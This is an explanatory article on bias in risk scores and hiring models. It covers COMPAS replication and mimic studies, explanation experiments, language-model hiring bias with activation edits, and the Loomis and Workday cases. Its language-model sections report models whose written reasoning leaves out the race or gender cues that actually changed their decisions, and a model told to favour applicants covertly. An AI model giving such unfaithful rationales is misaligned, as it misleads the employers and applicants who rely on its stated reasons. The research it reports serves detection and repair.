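In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tried to match COMPAS's accuracy with as few inputs as possible, rather than explain its scores. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model that used only age and the total number of previous convictions was almost identical to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. It was right about 67% of the time, as Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports, and Farid called the pattern it used "kind of obvious".

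Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated this result. People who learned after each prediction whether they had been right were 64% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own statistical model.

The result shows that a gap in error rates like the one ProPublica found can arise without questions about housing, friends or family. It doesn't show that COMPAS relies on age and convictions, because two models that are each right 65% of the time can disagree about as many as 70% of defendants if they are never both wrong about the same defendant.

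equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the researchers had misdescribed its product, because the risk score has six inputs and not 137. The difference is partly a matter of counting. Some of the inputs are summaries of several answers, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violence score. The larger number is still in circulation. In 2026 *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, described COMPAS as combining information from 137 questions to produce its risk classifications.

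equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their model on the same data they used to build it, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. With two inputs and thousands of defendants, this could hardly have made much difference, though a test in another county would have been better evidence. Finally, the company argued that equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS performs well. That may be so, but if two facts from a court file predict rearrest equally well, the long questionnaire adds little to the prediction.

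### Copying COMPAS with readable models

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, tried to find out how COMPAS uses its inputs. They trained two readable models on ProPublica's data. One, the mimic, learned to predict the COMPAS scores, and the other learned to predict who was actually rearrested. Both add up a separate curve for each input:

$$\text{score} = h_0 + h_1(\text{age}) + h_2(\text{race}) + h_3(\text{priors}) + \dots$$

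Because the two models have the same form, the researchers could compare them one curve at a time. If the mimic's curve for an input is higher than the rearrest model's, COMPAS appears to assign more risk to that input than the outcomes justify.

They first tried the method on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other signs. The mimic recovered all three weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. Another was the Chicago police's risk score. The police had published 16 pieces of information about people in their arrest data, but said the score used only eight. The mimic gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest, which included race and sex.

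For COMPAS, the number of prior offences had a similar effect in the two models, but race had a different effect. The mimic rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the rearrest records justified. It also overrated women's risk and underrated men's, which fits the lower reoffending rate ProPublica found among women with high scores.

The models also differed on the youngest defendants. The mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the rearrest model gave them the highest. Few defendants were that young, but the records support the rearrest model. According to figures in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, 173 of the 220 people aged 18 to 20 in ProPublica's data (79%) were arrested again.

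These findings need caution because the mimic was not a good copy. Its predictions were typically off by about two points on the ten-point scale, enough to turn a medium score of 6 into a low 4 or a high 8. When Tan and colleagues added data on 3,000 more defendants, the typical error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98.

The researchers suspected that their data lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses, so they checked whether the mimic and the rearrest model made similar errors. Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drug use, which also help to predict rearrest. Without those answers, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people. The two models' errors were weakly correlated for COMPAS, at 0.10 to 0.13, and the correlation was close to zero for the other three scores tested. The apparent effect of race in the mimic could therefore have come from answers that the researchers didn't have.

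### The dispute over age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the published version of their 2018 paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that missing inputs make this kind of copying unreliable. If age is related to answers the mimic can't use, the effect of those answers will appear in the mimic as an effect of age.

They looked instead for defendants whose scores depended almost entirely on age. Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and scores for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. Only the two ages can lower the total. At any age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people arrested for the first time who have nothing else raising their scores. The bottom edge of a graph of scores against age shows what age contributes.

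That edge was a curve, but it would be a straight line if the guide's formula were exact. On the general scale, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33 and by 0.021 after 50. On the violence scale, each extra year lowered it by 0.205 up to age 21 and by 0.026 after 48.

The method assumes that at most ages somebody has the lowest possible value on everything else. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal records, but they had no answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use. If they are right, COMPAS adds the most to the scores of the youngest defendants, which contradicts the low risk the mimic assigns to 18-year-olds.

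The curve matters for ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were more likely to get a medium or high score than similar white defendants. ProPublica's regression adjusted for age in three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. In the 2018 version, Rudin and colleagues report that the median Black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33. Both ages are in the middle band, but on the reconstructed curve the 27-year-old's raw score is 0.34 points higher (6 × 0.056). Because the regression has no adjustment for age differences within a band, some of that difference will show up as an effect of race. ProPublica had published its data and code, so other researchers could find the problem.

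Rudin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the simplest model's typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, and three other models showed similarly small improvements.

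However, a small change in error can hide a sizeable gap. In a sample where half the defendants are Black, error would improve by roughly that much if Black defendants' raw scores were 0.22 points higher than those of otherwise similar defendants. On the age curve, being four years younger raises the score by the same amount. The gap could come from the missing answers about work and drugs, so it doesn't prove that ProPublica was right, but the scores could still depend on proxies for race.

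The paper's simplest example is a model that uses only age and predicts a rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under. In the 2018 version, this model's false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. The paper's summary calls the model as "unfair" as COMPAS, which overstates the result, since the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates was 21 points. Still, the model produced about half of that gap without using race as an input.

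Rudin and colleagues quote parts of the reply that Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote for Northpointe. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "a clearly informal description" written for practitioners, and said that details about how the score transforms its inputs were beyond the guide's scope. In saying this, they came close to conceding that the age effect is curved. They added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues point out that the person being scored doesn't have that access.

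Northpointe's more damaging objection was that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. They had found surprisingly little connection between COMPAS scores and criminal history, but when they repeated the analysis with arrests, the connection became somewhat clearer. If the formula were public, nobody would have to guess what it counts. Rudin and colleagues wrote in their rejoinder that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

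### Where attributions mislead

Attributions describe only the model. In the two-input example, the 0.25 given to convictions reflects how the model uses them. It doesn't show that convictions make people reoffend, or that someone with many convictions has committed more crimes than a neighbour whom the police never caught. An attribution for Amazon's hiring tool could have revealed the penalty on the word "women's", but not why past applicants with that word in their résumés had done worse.

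**A model can divide weight among related inputs in many ways.** Suppose two inputs always rise and fall together, such as past arrests and past charges in a county where every arrest leads to one charge. A model could give all its weight to arrests, all of it to charges, or half to each. Every defendant's score would be the same, but the attributions would differ, and which version a developer gets may depend on arbitrary details of how the model was fitted. A proxy can also be hard to notice when it is spread across many inputs. If 20 inputs each contribute 0.005 to a gap of 0.10 between groups, none of them looks important.

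Filling in missing inputs causes another problem when inputs are related. If SHAP replaces a 19-year-old's age at first arrest with a value from another record, it may create a 19-year-old who was first arrested at 35. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be meaningless, but SHAP still uses it to calculate each input's share of the prediction.

One response is to examine many good models instead of one. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment that generated 350 nearly optimal models from ProPublica's data to see how important race was across all of them. If race matters a lot in some models and hardly at all in others, the data don't determine how much it matters, and an attribution from any one model would give false confidence.

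A zero share for race doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because race can't receive a share if it isn't an input. Tan and colleagues point out that deleting race makes bias harder to detect, because the effect spreads among all the inputs related to it. They therefore included race as an input to their mimic even where the original model might not have used it, and suggest that a flat curve for race would indicate that the original showed no racial bias.

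That conclusion is too strong. In the earlier hiring example, reviewers hired 20% of men and 10% of equally qualified women, and a screener without a gender column learned to subtract almost nine points for the word "women's". A model that mimicked this screener perfectly, given both gender and the word as inputs, would put the whole penalty on the word and none on gender, so the screener would appear not to be biased against women.

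Comparing two models can still expose the problem. A second model, trained on the reviewers' decisions with gender included, would attribute the entire ten-point difference to gender and none of it to the word. The screener is therefore penalising a word that has no effect of its own, which is strong evidence that the word is a proxy for gender. This comparison works only if the auditor has the applicants' gender and the past decisions.

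All these errors can happen by accident, but a developer can also deliberately build a biased model that looks fair to these tools.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

An employer or court might show explanations to the people who act on a model's output, hoping they will overrule it when it is unfair. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people in the United States, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time.

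Most of the applicants' details came from a real lending website, but the researchers added gender and college themselves and made the model favour men. In each round of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw only the college, which was sometimes a women's college. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

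Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but a chart that included college instead made no significant difference to their view of its fairness. People who saw either chart accepted fewer women than people who saw none. Even those who could see that gender counted against an applicant were, on average, more influenced by the model.

Their written comments suggest one reason. Some participants treated the chart as information about the applicant, and wrote of someone from a women's college that "the applicant didn't go to a good college". After learning that the model was biased, another participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

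The charts also made people's decisions slightly more accurate, but this is weak evidence in favour of the charts. The researchers had made repayment depend on gender in their data, so copying the model's bias could improve a participant's accuracy.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants could see applicants' colleges, and the researchers told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Those who were told this became more likely to call the model unfair, and those who also had the charts accepted more women than before. Yet this last group's decisions were not measurably fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings, so the warnings may have done little more than undo the effect of the charts.

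Earlier experiments that Goyal and colleagues summarise had similarly mixed results. Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlighting a protected attribute made people consider a model less fair and overrule it more often, even when doing so made the outcome less fair. In a study by Wang and colleagues, explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers removed the model's predictions. The type of explanation may also matter. Dodge and colleagues found that showing the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice unequal treatment, while describing how each input affected the decision made them think the model was fairer.

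The participants in Goyal and colleagues' study were not loan officers, and their answers didn't affect anyone's loan. On average, they still made fairer decisions than the model alone, with or without explanations. But one participant, who knew that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and was worried about gender bias, didn't know how to find it in the charts. A trained reviewer would face the same difficulty with a proxy, because a chart for one applicant can show that the college lowered that applicant's score, but not whether women's colleges generally lower scores. An auditor with the full set of records can check this by comparing many applicants.

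## Finding race and gender inside a language model

Unlike a risk score, a language model can give reasons in plain English, and many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. An employer who reads the chain of thought may still miss bias, because the model can produce a sensible argument for a decision that really depended on the applicant's name. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads a resume, and test how changing those numbers affects its decision.

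### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same resume under the names Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). The candidate had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude recommended interviewing Williams because the skills were "transferable". It rejected Baker, partly for having no experience at a modern technology company. The two chains of thought listed much the same strengths and weaknesses, and neither mentioned race or gender.

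In this test, Claude recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 resumes, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the written reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Chance may explain some of those changes, but it is unlikely to explain such a large overall gap.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decisions. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with a given factor and one without, and collects the tested model's decisions. The software reports a factor if it significantly shifts the decisions but the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

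The researchers ran this on the resumes from Karvonen and Marks with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five models favoured women and four favoured Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair, it approved a practising Hindu and rejected an otherwise identical practising Christian, discussing only the applicant's finances in both cases.

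To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants without disclosing it, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. The smaller effects are less certain, since about a third of the reported ones had confidence intervals that included zero. The method also can't find a factor that no person or model has proposed.

The same problem appears outside hiring. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* tested five models for 11 kinds of bias and found that bias in the written reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in the answers, usually below 0.6. A biased chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, though finding no bias in it is only weak evidence that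 the decision was fair.

### Why simple tests missed the bias

Karvonen and Marks started from tests in which language models had looked fair. They took 111 real IT resumes, changed the names and pronouns, and asked eight models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero, and the instructions seemed to work.

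The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap in these last three models, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

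To test whether the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, the researchers deleted it. The gaps stayed about the same, and they were similar with details from General Motors and Palantir.

In the online discussion of *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a reader suggested that the models were imitating how they predicted a screener at such companies would behave. Karvonen found this plausible, but noted that it didn't explain why asking for only the best candidates often raised the gap from about 2 points to 10.

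A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the instructions never removed the preference and the simple test was too lenient to show it. In that test, the four open models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so a small preference could rarely change a decision. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and a Black-sounding name raises a resume's score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts 95% of candidates, the gap in acceptance rates will be about 2 percentage points. If it accepts half of them, the same preference will produce a gap of about 8 points. With the company details, the four models accepted only 40% to 83% of candidates, so a preference could change more decisions. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation.

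The researchers also took anonymous resumes and added one line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. Models favoured candidates with ties to Howard or Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

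### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, for every word or part of a word. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, but a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction, a pattern in which many of the numbers rise or fall together.

To find a direction for gender, researchers run many texts about men and many similar texts about women through the model. They average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$. Differences that have nothing to do with gender tend to cancel out in the averages. The researchers then subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

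$$u = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\lVert r_+ - r_- \rVert}$$

For any activation $v$, the sum $v \cdot u = \sum_k v_k u_k$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction $u$. Resume-ranking software uses the same calculation to compare a resume with a job description.

Karvonen and Marks also divided each number in the difference by its usual spread before scaling, so that a few very variable numbers would not dominate. They found the directions using short scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions, which a language model had written for an earlier study. This made the later test harder, because directions from invented scenarios had to work on real resumes.

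### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Once they had the directions, the researchers could remove the difference between the groups while the model was running. First they computed the midpoint between the two group averages along the direction:

$$b = \frac{(r_+ \cdot u) + (r_- \cdot u)}{2}$$

They then replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the group averages along $u$ are 2.0 and −1.0, so the midpoint $b$ is 0.5. An activation at 1.8 is 1.3 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.3 times $u$ and moves it to 0.5. An activation at −0.7 is 1.2 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 1.2 times $u$ and also moves it to 0.5. Anything the activation encodes at right angles to $u$, which may include the candidate's experience, stays the same.

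Moving everyone to zero instead would also remove the difference, but zero can be an unusual value for the model. In this example, zero is twice as far from one group's average as from the other's. When the researchers tried moving everyone to zero, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

The final version edits the race and gender directions together, at every layer and for every word. This resembles correcting a simple hiring model by entering the same gender for every applicant, except that nobody has to record the applicants' gender.

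Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on the four open models. The gaps that remained were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt included company details.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
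|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability therefore fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If its race and gender gaps were 12 points each, raising every group to the rate of the most favoured one would increase overall acceptance by about 12 points. Acceptance rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must have changed something else about how the model judged candidates.

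### Why an edit is better evidence than a correlation

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about gender, but the model may not use it.

Editing a model's activations tests whether it uses information about race or gender. As in a paired test, the edit changes only one thing, the activation's position along one direction, and keeps the resume, name and instructions the same. If the gap between groups then disappears, the model's decisions must have depended on something along that direction.

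The edit also removed most of the advantage for Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had calculated the race direction without using colleges. If the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige, editing the race direction should have made little difference.

However, the direction includes whatever else differed between the two groups of texts. If the texts about Black people also mentioned poorer neighbourhoods, for example, the edit would remove some information about wealth too. An edit can also close the gap between groups by breaking the model, since a model that rejects everyone has no gap. Researchers therefore need to check acceptance rates and the model's general ability as well as the gap.

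This approach to bias in language models goes back at least to Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, who studied GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio became 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. They measured the total effect of the change as

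$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

To find which parts of the network carried this effect, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but set one part to the value it would have had if the word were "man". The resulting change in the ratio is that part's indirect effect. They also changed the word to "man" while keeping the part at its "nurse" value, to measure how much of the effect went through the rest of the network.

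Causal mediation is an idea borrowed from medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. A doctor would want to measure the two effects separately.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. For sentences about pairs of occupations, such as a nurse and a farmer, changing ten of the 144 heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. A version with random numbers in place of trained ones showed almost no gender effect, so the bias came from training, not the network's design.

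Later work shows that the best place to read a group's identity may not be where the model uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the outputs of attention heads with the outputs the same heads produced for a different group. At one layer, replacing the outputs of all 32 heads moved the predictions in the expected direction for groups defined by age and political party. For groups defined by race and religion, it had no significant effect, and replacing the output of one of those heads alone moved the predictions in the wrong direction.

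### Removing gender from a classifier

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for race and gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for removing an unwanted signal that nobody has identified beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

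The researchers used a very small language model to build a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could get every answer right using gender alone. They then found the 67 features that most affected its answers, and one researcher judged whether each was relevant to the profession. They removed the 55 judged irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

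The next table shows results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored as guesses about gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Right about profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
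| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the removal, the researchers retrained the classifier on the same lopsided data, and it did about as well as one trained on balanced data. This method could help an employer whose records contain very few successful women in a particular job. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results on this task with fewer features and less computing time.

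But this was an easy case for people to judge, since gender obviously has nothing to do with whether someone is a professor or a nurse. A feature that responds to "captain of the women's chess club" would be harder to classify, because it could reflect both gender and leadership. The method also can't examine what the autoencoder fails to capture, which in this study was 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

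Karvonen and Marks tried using race and gender features to predict which models would become biased when given company details. Models with more of these features among those that influenced their decisions seemed to develop larger gaps. But the researchers tested only a few models and could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### Race directions that did not transfer

A repair is much less useful if it stops working when an employer rewrites the prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested for this problem in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, using invented applications for university places and jobs.

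Researchers searched for a set of 500 directions in Gemma's activations that together represented race. They trained the search so that swapping the part of the activation along these directions between two applicants would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For university admissions, the best set had the same effect 85% of the time. They then replaced this part of each applicant's activation with its average over applicants of all races.

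| Gemma's admission rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| After | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |

The largest gap shrank from about 12 points to 5, but it also changed direction, with Black applicants now the most likely to be admitted and white applicants the least. The researchers mainly measured how much the decision varied when they gave the same qualifications to applicants of different races. The edit reduced this variation by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring.

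Telling Gemma not to discriminate worked much worse. It more than doubled the variation in hiring, and more emphatic wording led the model to reject everyone. Deleting 500 random directions, as a comparison, also led it to reject everyone, which gave it a perfect fairness score.

The race directions found in the admissions task also worked on the hiring task. But when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the application stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced the bias, but averaging the entire activation at that layer did too, so the race directions added little. The directions transferred even less well in LLaMA.

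Karvonen and Marks got much better results when they moved from invented scenarios to real resumes. They used larger models and edited one direction for race at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited 500 directions at one layer. A large set of directions may fit the details of one prompt too closely. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and prompts, so an employer should repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

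### Where the preference comes from

Researchers can locate a preference inside a model by editing the model, but they can't tell from the edit how training produced the preference. To test whether preference training, the later stage of training, overcorrects models in favour of women and minorities, they need to compare the same model before and after that stage.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations, using generated profiles that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. After alignment training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models from before and after this training, the training made the advantages for women and Black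 candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about 2.5 times as large.

These multiples exaggerate the change in the models' preferences. Before the later training, the models hardly responded to anything in the profile, including qualifications. Afterwards, they also gave qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. Much of the increase in the demographic effects may therefore have come from the models learning to use the profile at all.

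The result also doesn't fit the idea of overcorrection very well. The earlier versions of the models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so the later training seems to have strengthened an existing preference rather than reversed a prejudice.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that, in Olmo-3-32B, later training shifted the internal effect of being female or Black towards hiring. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect of disability slightly against hiring. They link this difference to the safety examples in the training data, which included about a third less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% less than for racial minorities. This link is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty would shrink.

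### What the edits can't reach

The edit by Karvonen and Marks covers only the contrasts between Black and white and between male and female. It probably wouldn't remove a penalty for disability, and they did not test it on other racial groups, non-binary people, age or pregnancy. Groups that don't form a simple pair may need several directions each. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, an effect the earlier study of the same resumes had not reported.

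The test prompts also could have been more realistic. They described the company at length but included hardly any job requirements, and all the resumes came from IT. In the online discussion, Karvonen agreed that fuller job descriptions would be a useful extension and said the study had not compared the edit with ordinary retraining on fairer examples. Retraining might work as well, and many developers already know how to do it.

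A model may also represent groups differently even when its decisions don't differ between them. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise in the models' activations by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements from beginners. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along this direction raised the share of candidates hired from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by race and gender, although the models hired all groups at similar rates.

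Fuentes and Mueller regard this as a hidden bias that a different prompt might bring out. That is possible, but the experiment used a large push to change decisions, and the natural differences between groups may be too small to have the same effect. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so the direction can't be a simple measure of the model's estimate of a candidate's suitability.

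The most practical obstacle is access, because editing activations requires a copy of the model and control over the computer that runs it. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not edit these models, because their developers keep the internal numbers private. An employer that uses such a model can change the prompt or remove names from resumes, but only the developer can edit the directions.

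## Who can demand an explanation

A developer can test and inspect its own model, but the defendants and job applicants it scores usually can't. They would need the formula, other people's results, or at least a truthful explanation of their own results. Courts and legislatures in the United States and Europe have had to decide how much of this information a person can demand.

### A sentence based partly on a secret formula

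The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

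Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how the software had turned his record into a score. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered gender.

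Loomis relied on earlier cases in which judges had used reports that defendants were not allowed to see. The court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 past arrests. He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

Knowing the inputs gives a defendant some protection against clerical errors but doesn't reveal how much each input counts. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out how much they had raised his score.

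Secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor. The state said that men and women got the same assessment, and that the software then ranked each person against others of the same sex. These methods could move a man's score in opposite directions. Suppose a raw score is higher than those of 70% of men and 85% of women. Ranking people within their own sex would give a man with that score an 8 and a woman a 9, whereas counting male gender as a risk factor would raise the man's score. The court did not settle which method COMPAS used, but it held that using gender made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process. Loomis had not raised equal protection, a separate constitutional claim.

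The court ruled against Loomis 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score.

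The court also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS assessment. It has to tell the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
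- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate, but they don't help a judge decide how much to discount a particular score. The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to enforce, because a judge influenced by the score can usually find other grounds for the same sentence. Researchers in Virginia detected that kind of influence by comparing many defendants just above and below a cutoff, which an appeal court reviewing one case can't do.

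Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's failure to understand COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without explanation. The case made public some of the questions used to produce one man's scores, but not how any of them were weighted.

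### Mobley v. Workday

Loomis at least knew he had a score. Job applicants often don't know whether software ranked them, let alone why it ranked them low.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleged that its AI recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over 40, joined the case, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. They said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday, and that employers had almost always rejected them without an interview.

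The court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable, since employers make the hiring decisions. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of advancing and rejecting applicants (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case (Proskauer, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*). Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims (Marbella, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, 2026).

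The agent theory also makes an explanation easier to get. An employer may know little about how a vendor's model works, while the vendor has technical records and data from many employers. As a party to the case, Workday has to hand over relevant evidence.

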